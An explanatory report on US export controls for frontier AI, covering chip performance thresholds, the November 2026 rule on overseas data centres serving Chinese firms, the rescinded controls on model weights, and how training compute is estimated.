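# Export controls on frontier AI: what they cover, and how penalties for unauthorised export are written into law

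## What is an export control, and which parts of an AI system can it cover?

An export control is a rule that forbids sending listed goods, software or technology abroad without a government licence. Governments have long applied such rules to weapons and to items with both civilian and military uses ("dual-use" items), such as machine tools, some chemicals and encryption software. Advanced AI chips are dual-use because the same chips in a data centre can run an online shop or train a model that helps an army choose targets. The first broad US rules on these chips date from October 2022. The United States has since extended its controls to foreign data centres that rent out computing power and, from June 2026, to AI models themselves.

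### The statute, the regulations and the agency

The legal basis for US export controls is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which, unlike earlier export control statutes, has no expiry date. The Act requires the President to control exports of items under US jurisdiction, whether the sender is American or foreign. This applies whatever the form of the deal, including sales, joint ventures and shipments from a company to its own office abroad.

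The Secretary of Commerce administers the controls day to day. Another section of the U.S. Code requires the Secretary to keep a list of controlled items, keep another of dangerous foreign persons and end uses, require licences, and create exceptions where they make sense. It also lets the Secretary notify an individual company that it needs a licence for an export. This notice, which lawyers call an "is-informed letter", takes effect at once and needs no public rulemaking.

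Within the Commerce Department, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the detailed rules, which bear the name Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and enforces them. The latest chip rule, of November 2026, is an oddity here. Its press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. ("Super Intelligence" is the term that US government documents now use for AI, under an executive order.)

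Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Prohibitions*, the part of the EAR that sets out the bans, nobody needs a licence unless the regulations expressly require one. The bans cover exports, which take an item out of the United States; reexports, which take it from one foreign country to another; and in-country transfers, which change its user or its use within a single foreign country.

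An exporter checks whether a ban applies by starting with the Commerce Control List, where every entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). In 3A090, the entry for advanced chips, the 3 stands for electronics, the A for physical equipment and components, and 090 for the specific entry. Computers that contain such chips fall under 4A090. Each entry gives its reasons for control, such as national security, and a separate Country Chart shows which of those reasons require a licence for each destination country. Goods that fall under the EAR but match no entry are classified as EAR99, and most can be exported without a licence.

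A licence is BIS's permission for a specific transaction. A licence exception is a provision in the regulations that lets an exporter who meets all its conditions ship without applying for a licence. Exceptions mostly lift requirements that come from the control list, and seldom lift those based on who the buyer is or what the buyer plans to do with the item.

For those who must apply for a licence, the outcome depends heavily on the review policy, which tells officials how to treat applications of a given type. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse an application unless the applicant can show why it should be approved. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each application without that presumption. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can therefore loosen or tighten a control considerably without changing the list of controlled items. In January 2026, its *Revision to License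 Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips bound for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The change applies to Nvidia's H200, its equivalents and weaker chips, all of which still need a licence. According to the Federal Register, a seller's shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it ships to customers in the United States, and the buyer must screen its own users to prevent unauthorised remote access.

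### What triggers a licence requirement

Licence requirements most often depend on the combination of item and destination. A 3A090 chip needs a licence for export to China but generally not to Britain. The strictest rules for AI chips apply to Macau and to Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China and Russia.

Other requirements depend on what the buyer will do with an item (end-use controls) or who the buyer is (end-user controls). Both can apply to anything subject to the EAR, listed or not, so an ordinary office computer can need a licence if the purchaser is on the Entity List, BIS's register of foreign companies and organisations it considers a threat. For AI chips, the location of the buyer's headquarters matters as well as the delivery address. Sending them to a Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company requires a licence, because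 the subsidiary's ultimate parent is in a D:5 country.

End-use controls can also apply because of the model that someone will train on the chips. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, describes May 2025 guidance that an exporter may need a licence for training chips if it knows that the resulting model could support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in an arms-embargoed country.

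All of this presupposes that US law applies to the item in the first place, which is not obvious for chips. A chip that an American firm designs, a Taiwanese factory makes and a Malaysian data centre buys may never enter the United States. US law follows it anyway, by means of the foreign direct product rule. A "direct product", in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign "Direct Product" Rules (FDPR)* (2024), is the immediate product of using some technology or software. The version of the rule for advanced computing, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, offers two routes to coverage:

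- The chip is itself the direct product of specified technology or software that is subject to the EAR.
- A factory, or a major component of one, produced the chip, and that factory or component is in turn the direct product of specified US technology or software.

The second route is very broad because a "major component" is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. A single machine derived from US technology can therefore bring the chips that pass through it under US law. In late 2024 the rule applied only to certain destinations and to companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. It now applies worldwide, and the November 2026 rule did not change that, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026).

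A foreign-made chip covered by the rule is treated like one made in the United States. The exporter has to classify it and check the destination, the buyer and the use to determine whether the export needs a licence.

### Four things a government might control

A government that wants to keep an AI capability from a rival can intervene at several points, but a rule that covers one does not cover the others.

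*Chips and servers* are the hardware used to train and run models. US controls on them are older and more detailed than those on other parts of an AI system, and include list entries, technical thresholds and the foreign direct product rule.

*Model weights* are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy without the developer's help. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first US control on weights, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It created a new entry, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of certain advanced closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private. Open-weight models, whose weights are free to download, were exempt. BIS never enforced the rule, and the June 2026 control on models came instead in a letter to one company.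 In November 2026, BIS deleted the entry, so the control list no longer has a separate entry for weights.

*Remote access* means using chips or a model over a network without receiving the hardware or the weights. For years US export law barely restricted it. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS issued an opinion in January 2009 that selling computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed it in 2014. BIS also took the view that a company exported nothing by letting foreigners use a program on its US server, provided that they could not download the program and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. A Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could therefore rent them in a third country.

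The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrows that gap indirectly, by attaching the licence requirement to the hardware rather than declaring that renting out computing power is an export. Anyone sending advanced chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, needs a BIS licence if they know the centre will provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. BIS describes this as a "logical extension" of the existing ban on shipping chips to those same companies. That seems fair for chips, but remote use of a *model* is a different matter, and the rule barely covers it.

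*Outputs* are what a model returns to its user, such as text, code or images. None of the US rules from October 2022 to November 2026 makes a model's answers a controlled item in their own right, but existing law probably still covers some of them. The EAR already control technology, so an answer that explained how to produce a listed item might well fall under the existing entry for that know-how. Outputs also matter because a competitor can train its own model on them.

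### An imaginary sale to Malaysia

Suppose a company in Texas wants to sell several thousand AI servers to a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. The example is realistic. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that Malaysia has attracted nearly US$100 billion in data centre investment since 2021. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Steps overview* reduces the exporter's task to five questions about the transaction.

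Servers that contain 3A090 chips are classified under 4A090. Shipping them from Texas makes them subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). If a factory in Taiwan assembled them instead, they would still be subject to the EAR under the foreign direct product rule.

Whether a licence is required depends partly on the destination. Until November 2026, exporting the chips to Malaysia would not by itself have required one. It now does, as does exporting them to Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS sees an unusually high risk of diversion there, meaning that chips move on from their declared buyer or country to a forbidden one. This particular requirement does not apply if the data centre belongs to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the seller files certain reports.

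The seller has to check the buyer against BIS's lists and trace its ownership up through any parent companies, because a Chinese parent would be enough to require a licence. The seller should also check the data centre's tenants. CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026) reports that Malaysia has officially advised operators not to host, lease space to or serve seven companies on US blacklists, including Megaspeed of Singapore.

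The hardest question now is how the buyer will use its purchase. The seller needs a licence if it knows that the centre will supply Chinese companies with computing power above the threshold in the November rule. This applies even if the centre's owner is American, because the exemption for US-owned buyers covers only the country requirement. BIS reviews such applications case by case. One exempt use is commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for an online shop's customers or posts for a social media feed.

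The last question, "What else do they do?", concerns conduct such as financing or freight forwarding for a weapons project. The operator of an ordinary data centre should have no such conduct to report.

The seller's answers can go out of date. If the centre signs up a large Chinese customer a year later, its owner or operator must get a licence for the change of use. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even if the owner or operator had no part in the original sale. A seller who learns that the centre went ahead without a licence must stop servicing the machines, because the EAR forbid anyone to service an item knowing that a violation has occurred in connection with it.

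### Why chips came first

Hardware is the easiest of the four to control. Chips are physical objects that pass through factories, warehouses and customs posts, whereas a thief can copy a file of weights without removing the original. Few firms can make the most advanced chips, and training a frontier model takes so many of them that smuggling a handful would not help a developer much.

ECRA's statement of policy offers some official support for this reasoning. Congress found that controls imposed by one country alone are generally less effective on items that are widely available from foreign sources, and few products fit that description less than advanced AI chips did. The blogger ishanvnagpal, in *Decoding the Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR)*, says the approach targets "choke points" in the supply chain and depends on the continued dominance of US technology. The controls can therefore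 work only while that dominance lasts, because a buyer who can get comparable chips from a supplier that uses no American technology does not need a US licence.

### Timeline

- October 2022: BIS issues the first broad controls on advanced AI chips and on supercomputer and chipmaking uses, later amended by the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).
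- January 2025: BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, with worldwide chip licensing and the first control on model weights.
- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- January 2026: BIS moves certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.
- June 2026: The Commerce Department sends a letter to Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, that applies export controls to its most advanced models.
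- November 2026: BIS issues the remote access rule, adds licence requirements for Malaysia and four other countries, and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

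## How does the law decide which chips and data centres are covered?

US law identifies an advanced AI chip by its performance, not its name. The control list entry for such chips, 3A090, uses a formula and a set of limits, so it covers any new chip whose performance is high enough. The November 2026 rule extends the same calculation to data centres by adding up the chips that certain customers can use.

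### Scoring a chip

The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced in October 2023:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations a chip can perform, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third (A × B + C), which is most of what a chip does when it trains or runs a neural network. The formula includes a 2 because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition separately, so 2 × MacTOPS usually equals the speed on the chip's datasheet. The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. Chips typically handle 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and multiplying by the bit length corrects for that.

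Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Multiplying 989 by the bit length, 16, gives a TPP of about 15,800. With 8-bit numbers the speed doubles and the bit length halves, so the result is the same. If a chip's results differ between bit lengths, its TPP is the highest one.

An exporter can calculate a chip's total processing performance (TPP) without testing it, because the rule uses the theoretical peak speed and assumes this is the highest speed the manufacturer claims in its manuals or brochures. The rule counts only "dense" calculations, in which the chip does not skip zeros in the data. Some chips can skip them, and Nvidia advertises twice the speed for that mode, which would give the H100 a TPP of more than 31,000.

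The second measure is performance density: TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The area includes only logic dies (pieces of silicon that do the calculating) with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional type that advanced factories produce. An H100 measures about 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19. The October 2023 limits combine the two measures:

| TPP | Performance density | Paragraph |
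|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | 3A090.a |
| 1,600 to under 4,800 | 5.92 or more | 3A090.a |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | 3A090.b |
| 1,600 to under 2,400 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | 3A090.b |

The entry excludes chips with a TPP under 4,800 that their maker does not design or market for data centres, so it does not cover most gaming cards. BIS created a licence exception for more powerful gaming cards and for 3A090.b chips meant for data centres. The seller notifies BIS before the first shipment to China, and BIS has 25 days to review the sale with other agencies. Paragraph 3A090.c covers the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside AI chips.

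Many servers with such chips fall outside 4A090 because another entry already covered them, for instance because they encrypt data. BIS therefore added a paragraph ending in ".z" to nine such entries. An encrypting server with H100s inside may be a 5A002.z item, with the same licence requirement for its AI chips as under 4A090.

### Redesigned chips

The first version of 3A090, from October 2022, required a licence only for chips that reached 4,800 on an older version of the TPP scale and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia then made chips for China that kept the same calculating speed but exchanged data more slowly. The A800, a version of the A100, ran at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600, so it needed no licence. The H800 was the equivalent version of the H100. According to The Republic of Agora (2025), BIS found that the slightly slower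 chips Nvidia went on selling to China provided "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

In October 2023 BIS dropped the exchange rate from the test. The A800 calculates as fast as the A100, with a TPP of about 5,000, so it now needed a licence. The density limits prevent another workaround, in which a designer replaces one large chip with four small ones, each under the TPP limit, and a customer puts all four in the same server. Small chips from an advanced factory have a high density, and the table's second row covers them down to a TPP of 1,600. A chip with a TPP just under 4,800 would need about 3,000 square millimetres of silicon, nearly the area of four H100s, to fall outside the entry altogether.

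Nvidia redesigned its chip again. The H20 performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9, just under the limits of 2,400 and 3.2. It has about 15% of the H100's calculating speed, whereas the A800 had kept all of the A100's. But the H20's memory is faster than the H100's. TPP doesn't include memory, which matters a lot when a chip runs a finished model. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too. Designers can aim just below a published limit, and a notice to one company is the quick way to deal with a chip that lands there.

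The formula also depends on accurate performance figures, but a factory that makes chips for an outside designer may not know how fast they will run or who will use them. The rules therefore presume that certain advanced logic chips are 3A090.a chips for data centres, unless the factory overcomes the presumption in one of several permitted ways. The November 2026 rule removes some of these options, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. According to Morrison Foerster, the change affects factories and the companies that package and test chips when the designer is not one that BIS classes as "approved" or "authorized".

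### The January 2026 rule on H200-class chips

A chip above the 3A090 limits needs a licence for China, but a second, much higher set of limits now determines how officials treat the application. The rule (Federal Register, 2026) allows case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 gigabytes per second. DRAM bandwidth is the rate at which the chip exchanges data with its memory, which TPP does not measure.

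Nvidia's H200 calculates as fast as the H100 but has faster memory, at 4,800 gigabytes per second, and passes easily. AMD's MI325X, the other chip the rule names, passes narrowly. Its published speeds imply a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's newer B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, fails.

To get case-by-case review, the applicant must also accept a long list of conditions:

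- Exports may not delay any US customer's order for the applicant's advanced chips, or take factory capacity from similar or better chips for US users.
- The cap on exports to China and Macau, at half of US sales, applies to aggregate TPP since the product's first commercial shipment in the United States, so the allowance grows as US sales do.
- An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States must test samples from every shipment there before export. It may have no financial stake in any party to the deal.
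- The applicant must list intended remote users from China, Russia and six other places, and confirm that no military user will get access.
- If the buyer rents out the chips, neither it nor its customers may pass on model weights trained on them to an undisclosed user without BIS's permission.

The easier review applies only to exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. Shipping an H200 to China from a third country, or exporting one to a Chinese company's data centre in Singapore, still faces a presumption of denial. On paper, a Chinese company therefore has a better chance of getting H200s at home than abroad, though shipping from the United States does allow the laboratory to test the chips first. BIS expected the change to add about 100 licence applications a year.

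In the same month, Congress was considering limits on remote access to chips. *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, describes the two developments as sending "mixed signals".

### From chips to data centres

US rules have had a test for whole computing sites since October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted certain items for any "supercomputer" in China. The regulations define a supercomputer as a system with at least 100 petaflops (100,000 trillion operations per second) of 64-bit computing power in a space of 41,600 cubic feet or less. The control did not cover a data centre in Malaysia, even if its customers were Chinese.

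The November 2026 rule addresses such sites in a new section of the EAR, 744.24. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips in-country needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. The section covers 3A090 chips other than memory, 4A090 computers, the related .z items, and associated software and technology.

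The limit of 12,000,000 is equivalent to about 758 H100s at 15,824 each, or roughly 95 servers of eight chips. Reaching it would take about 2,400 A100s but only about 333 B200s. Because the limit is a fixed amount of computing power, it allows fewer chips with each faster generation.

A cluster of 758 H100s is small by the standards of frontier AI. Even at full theoretical speed, it would need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold some laws use to identify the largest models. A limit at this level therefore also restricts smaller training runs and the everyday running of models. That fits the stated aim, since the Bureau of Industry and Security refers to computing power suitable for "training or running" advanced models.

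TPP measures speed, so on its face the limit concerns how much computing power customers can use at once, not how long they can use it. A company that rents 750 H100s all year stays below the limit, while one that rents 800 for a week does not.

It is less clear whose use counts. BIS's explanation of the rule refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and in another for "companies". If each customer counts separately, an operator could rent 700 H100s to each of two unrelated Chinese companies without passing the limit. Adding the two together would put the operator over the limit, so a cautious operator will count them that way.

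The limit applies to a single data centre or to several "linked data centers" together. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator with 400 H100s for Chinese customers in Johor and 400 more in Jakarta would exceed the limit if it ran the two sites as one system. The firm suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves these customers from the rest.

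The seller must know of the prohibited use at the time of the transaction. Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness that the use is highly probable, which officials can infer when someone disregards known facts or deliberately avoids learning them. A seller who declines to ask who will rent the chips can therefore still be treated as knowing about the prohibited use. BIS expects data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters to do "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on indirect ownership.

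*Foreign-made servers.* Foreign products with only a small share of controlled US content normally fall outside the EAR. Section 744.24 removes this *de minimis* exemption, so building US chips into a foreign server does not avoid the licence requirement.

BIS exempts recommender systems because it judges that they "do not pose the same national security threat". The exemption matters to Chinese online shops and social media companies that use data centres abroad.

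*Existing services.* The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. A data centre that already provided more than the limit to Chinese companies has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If it continues without one, it may "face future export restrictions". Shipments already in transit have a separate 30-day grace period, subject to conditions.

### Five more countries, and an exclusion for American firms

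The rule also changes which destinations are enough on their own to require a licence for chips. It restores the licence requirement for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which the United States lists because of national security concerns, missile technology and arms embargoes respectively. It also adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

The licence requirement for these five countries excludes US-headquartered companies, so a Malaysian or Japanese owner of a data centre in Johor needs a licence under this provision, while an American owner of an identical one does not. BIS presumably considers American owners easier to supervise, but the exclusion also gives them a commercial advantage.

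The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. BIS also says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion. It says it could respond in several ways, including by restricting imports from the country or lowering its status in the export control system.

### Why the rule controls chips and not the cloud service

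Under section 744.24, renting out computing power is still not an export in itself. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* interprets the rule as narrowing BIS's earlier opinions on cloud computing without entirely overturning them.

BIS is on firmer legal ground controlling chips than computing services. ECRA clearly lets it regulate the export, reexport and in-country transfer of items, including chips, but it is less clear that BIS could regulate computing services in the same way. Congress may yet settle the question with the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 (Wise, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*). Controlling chips also lets BIS apply the foreign direct product rule to those made abroad.

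A control on chips applies only when there is an event involving the chips, such as a new shipment. When an existing data centre signs up a large Chinese customer, no hardware moves and the chips may keep the same owner, so BIS relies on the definition of an in-country transfer, which includes a change of use. A court might accept this because the definition refers to use, but this reading is further from the ordinary meaning of "export" than anything else in the rule.

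The law is even harder to apply to services that began before the rule. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about their legal status "significant but contestable". The rule's sanction for missing the 90-day deadline is a threat of future export restrictions. This avoids much of the difficulty, because even an operator that has broken no law wants to be able to buy the next generation of chips.

This approach leaves a gap for data centres inside the United States. A chipmaker that sells to a data centre in Virginia exports nothing, so section 744.24 does not require a licence for that sale, even if the centre's customers are Chinese. The rule concerns overseas data centres, and the Bureau of Industry and Security said in its press release that the purpose is to stop circumvention through "data centers in third countries".

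### Staying under the limit

The simplest way around a limit on each data centre is to use several data centres. If a Chinese AI company rents 700 H100s from each of five unrelated providers, each provider supplies about 11.1 million TPP, which is below the limit. But the company has 3,500 chips in total, with more than four times the TPP permitted at one data centre.

Splitting a single large training run across five providers would make it slower and more expensive, because the chips have to exchange results constantly and connections between distant sites are much slower than those inside a building. Other work is easy to split, including answering users' questions with a finished model, testing many small design changes and generating training data. The limit therefore seems to hinder large training runs more than the use of finished models, although BIS wants to restrict both.

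The company could also connect the five sites itself. They might then meet the definition of linked data centres, which includes digital links. But each provider would know only about its own 700 chips, so it would probably not need a licence.

A second weakness is that ownership can be hidden. The test depends on a company's headquarters and ultimate parent, and both can be hard to establish when a chain of companies runs through places with secret ownership registers. The test also does not cover a firm genuinely headquartered in Singapore, even if its founders, staff and customers are Chinese. The rule covers indirect access, so a licence is still required if a local reseller rents 1,000 H100s and passes them on to a Chinese client. But the operator's contract is with the reseller, and the operator may never learn the client's name.

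Operators know who pays, how many chips each account has reserved and which sites they have networked together. They ought to question a new company with no website that reserves 700 H100s and pays through a third country. It is harder for them to find out what a customer does with the chips, because cloud providers generally avoid looking at their customers' code and data. This particularly weakens the exemption for recommender systems, because the chips that train a shop's product recommendations can also train a language model, and an operator may have little beyond the customer's word to tell which one the customer is training.

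These methods differ from smuggling through third countries because no chips are moved. The customer has to divide its work, disguise its ownership or lie about its purpose. That will deter some companies, especially large ones with a reputation to protect, but a determined buyer with modest needs can probably get the computing power.

### The government's reasons and industry's objections

BIS argues that access to large amounts of computing power is dangerous wherever the chips are. It lists military and intelligence uses that advanced models could support, including the development of weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. The argument is strongest for large training runs and weaker at the level of 758 H100s, where ordinary commercial work is also common. Case-by-case review allows officials to approve such work.

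The chip industry has long objected to how BIS makes these rules. In comments on the October 2022 controls, one party said that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the rules and that smaller companies would "over-comply" by giving up lawful trade. BIS disagreed but simplified the calculation. Others asked for longer notice, and BIS replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment and parts.

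The Semiconductor Industry Association, the US chipmakers' trade body, similarly called the AI Diffusion Rule "poorly calibrated" and criticised the government for writing it without formal industry consultation (SIA, 2025). The November 2026 rule is open to the same procedural criticism. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that BIS issued the 132-page rule without prior notice and comment, citing its authority under ECRA. China's Commerce Ministry objected within a day of the announcement and, according to *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (EconoTimes, 2026), warned of countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally.

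The rule is already in force, but BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and can amend it afterwards, as it amended the October 2022 chip test a year later. Morrison Foerster says companies should consider commenting, particularly on the 12,000,000 limit and on how operators must add up linked sites.

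## How can the law decide which AI models are covered?

US export law has limits for chips and for data centres, but it has no general test for which AI models are covered. The United States has written such a test only once, as ECCN 4E091 in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. BIS never enforced it and has since deleted it, but its drafters had to answer most of the questions a future rule would raise.

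### The 10^26 line

ECCN 4E091 covered the "parameters", meaning the weights, of any AI model trained with 10^26 or more operations. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had already used that number to decide which developers had to report their training runs to the government.

BIS argued that a lower threshold would achieve little, because models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations were already stored around the world and foreign suppliers offered similar ones. Government experts also expected the next generation of models, above the threshold, to make weapons development and cyberattacks significantly easier. BIS called training compute a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance and said it would consider better measures as they appeared.

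The entry covered weights but not the surrounding code because a model's design is often public or easy to reconstruct, while producing the weights takes thousands of advanced chips. Someone who holds the weights can also remove the safeguards that stop a chatbot from helping with tasks such as making a chemical weapon. A leak is also permanent, and BIS gave the example of a terrorist organisation that obtains one copy and keeps the model's full abilities.

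### What counted towards the total

All training counted toward the threshold, including fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model to a task). A closed-weight model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and fine-tuned with another 1.5 × 10^25 would have exceeded it. Collecting and cleaning the data did not count.

Training data written by another model made the operations harder to count. Under 4E091, if more than 10% of a model's training used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations that generated the data. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations that trained it. Suppose a developer trains a small model with 5 × 10^24 operations, a fifth of them on answers from its own unreleased larger model, which took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. The small model's own training is far below the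 threshold, but its total under 4E091 would have been at least 2.05 × 10^26, so the entry would have covered it.

This was a sensible way to deal with distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers, but it relied on the developer knowing the larger model's training compute. Developers know this figure for their own models, but a company that bought answers from a competitor would usually have had to guess it.

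### Open-weight models and a line that could rise

The entry did not cover open-weight models, regardless of how much compute was used to train them. US export rules generally do not cover published technology, and BIS also gave policy reasons for the exclusion. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations at the time, and it judged the best open-weight models weaker than the best closed ones. It also thought open weights were doing more good than harm at that point, since they let small research groups study safety and small companies build products such as translation apps.

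The entry also excluded models derived from open-weight ones, unless the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the compute needed to match the best open-weight model, whichever was higher. (BIS's explanation of the rule gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25, which looks like a drafting error.) The percentage limit is higher when matching the best open-weight model takes more than 10^26 operations, so better open models would have allowed more fine-tuning.

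The entry also excluded any closed model trained with fewer operations than a developer using the most efficient published methods would need to match the best open-weight model on widely used benchmarks. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model that was worse than a free one. If a new open-weight model had taken 3 × 10^26 operations to match, closed models trained with fewer operations would no longer have needed a licence. The open-weight model could have come from any country, so a Chinese company could have loosened a US export control by publishing the weights of such a model.

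To tell whether this exclusion applied, a developer had to estimate how much compute it would take to reproduce someone else's model. It could classify its own model using guidance from BIS or technical opinions from the Energy Department and the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, if they had published any. Otherwise it could ask BIS for a ruling. National Law Review's *The Parting Blow* (2025) warned that self-classification might give developers "a headache (or nightmares)".

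### Who could receive the weights

The rule required a licence for every destination for models above the threshold. It favoured recipients headquartered in the United States or 18 other places, including Britain, Japan, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan.

Companies from these places could use a licence exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization to receive weights, even at a site in a third country, unless the site was in Macau or a D:5 country. An American developer could therefore have stored its weights in its own data centre in Johor. A Malaysian company there would have had to apply for a licence, and BIS would have reviewed the application with a presumption of denial, according to the regulatory text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025).

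Storage in third countries came with detailed security conditions:

- The weights had to sit on dedicated devices that held no other organisation's data.
- The operator had to limit how fast information could leave through each connection. If someone could extract the weights through it in six months or less, the connection had to be a narrow, reviewed interface.
- An accredited outside assessor had to certify the site's security every year.
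- The server area could have no windows, and the site needed roving guards or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time.

BIS also tried to stop weights from leaving the US through cloud providers. A US provider had to treat it as a warning sign if it helped a foreign-owned company train a model above the threshold and the company's parent was outside the favoured group of countries. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the weights. If so, the provider had to apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one.

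### Weights trained abroad

A control on American weights alone would have encouraged developers to train elsewhere. BIS therefore wrote a foreign direct product rule for weights, modelled on the one for chips. The rule treated a cluster of AI chips as a "plant" that manufactures weights. If the plant or a major component of it was subject to the EAR and fell under one of the chip entries, any weights it produced using more than 10^26 operations were also subject to the EAR.

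Suppose a company in Abu Dhabi had trained such a model on Nvidia H100s in its own data centre. It would have needed a US licence to send the weights to a partner in Egypt, even though no American had taken part in the training and the weights had never been in the United States. Compressing the model afterwards, or fine-tuning it on chips outside US control, would not have removed the licence requirement.

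This reaches even further than the chip rules. A factory's machines produce a chip directly, whereas a model also depends on data, code and engineers that may have no American connection. BIS justified the reach on the grounds that the weights are equally dangerous wherever someone trains them. It also considered training at this scale impossible without advanced chips, and found that many foreign developers used chips made with US technology.

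### Twenty-two months on paper

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters had until 15 May to comply. Chip and AI executives objected, as did European Union officials who feared losing access to chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it.

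The announcement was only a press release, so the entry stayed in the regulations. The law firm Pillsbury said this left companies to make "risk-based decisions for compliance". In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to determine whether the press release was a rule. In February 2026 BIS sent the White House a draft to rescind parts of the framework but withdrew it two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The formal removal came on 19 November 2026, in the same rule that set the data centre limit. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept one of the 2025 licence exceptions, for chip manufacturing.

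### How to estimate training compute

A threshold of 10^26 operations is only useful if someone can count them. The usual estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the amount of training data, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). BIS put the reasoning behind the formula in the entry itself, using a single layer of a neural network. To process one token, the layer multiplies by each weight once and adds the result to a running total. That is two operations per weight. The training program then works backwards to find out how each weight contributed to the error, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations. The total is six per weight for every token.

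Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from July 2024, makes a convenient example because Meta published both numbers. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

This matches the figure that Meta gave, and it is a little under 40% of the 4E091 threshold.

The formula needs more care with newer models. Many use a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only part of the network. Microsoft AI (2026) describes its MAI-Thinking-1 as having 1 trillion parameters in total but only 35 billion active ones, meaning those used for any given token. If a developer trained such a model on 20 trillion tokens, the formula would give 4.2 × 10^24 operations using the active parameters, far below the threshold, and 1.2 × 10^26 using all of them, which is above it. The active count is the right one,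 because the threshold in 4E091 was based on the operations that training required, and idle parameters add none. A rule that referred only to "parameters" would invite disputes over which count to use.

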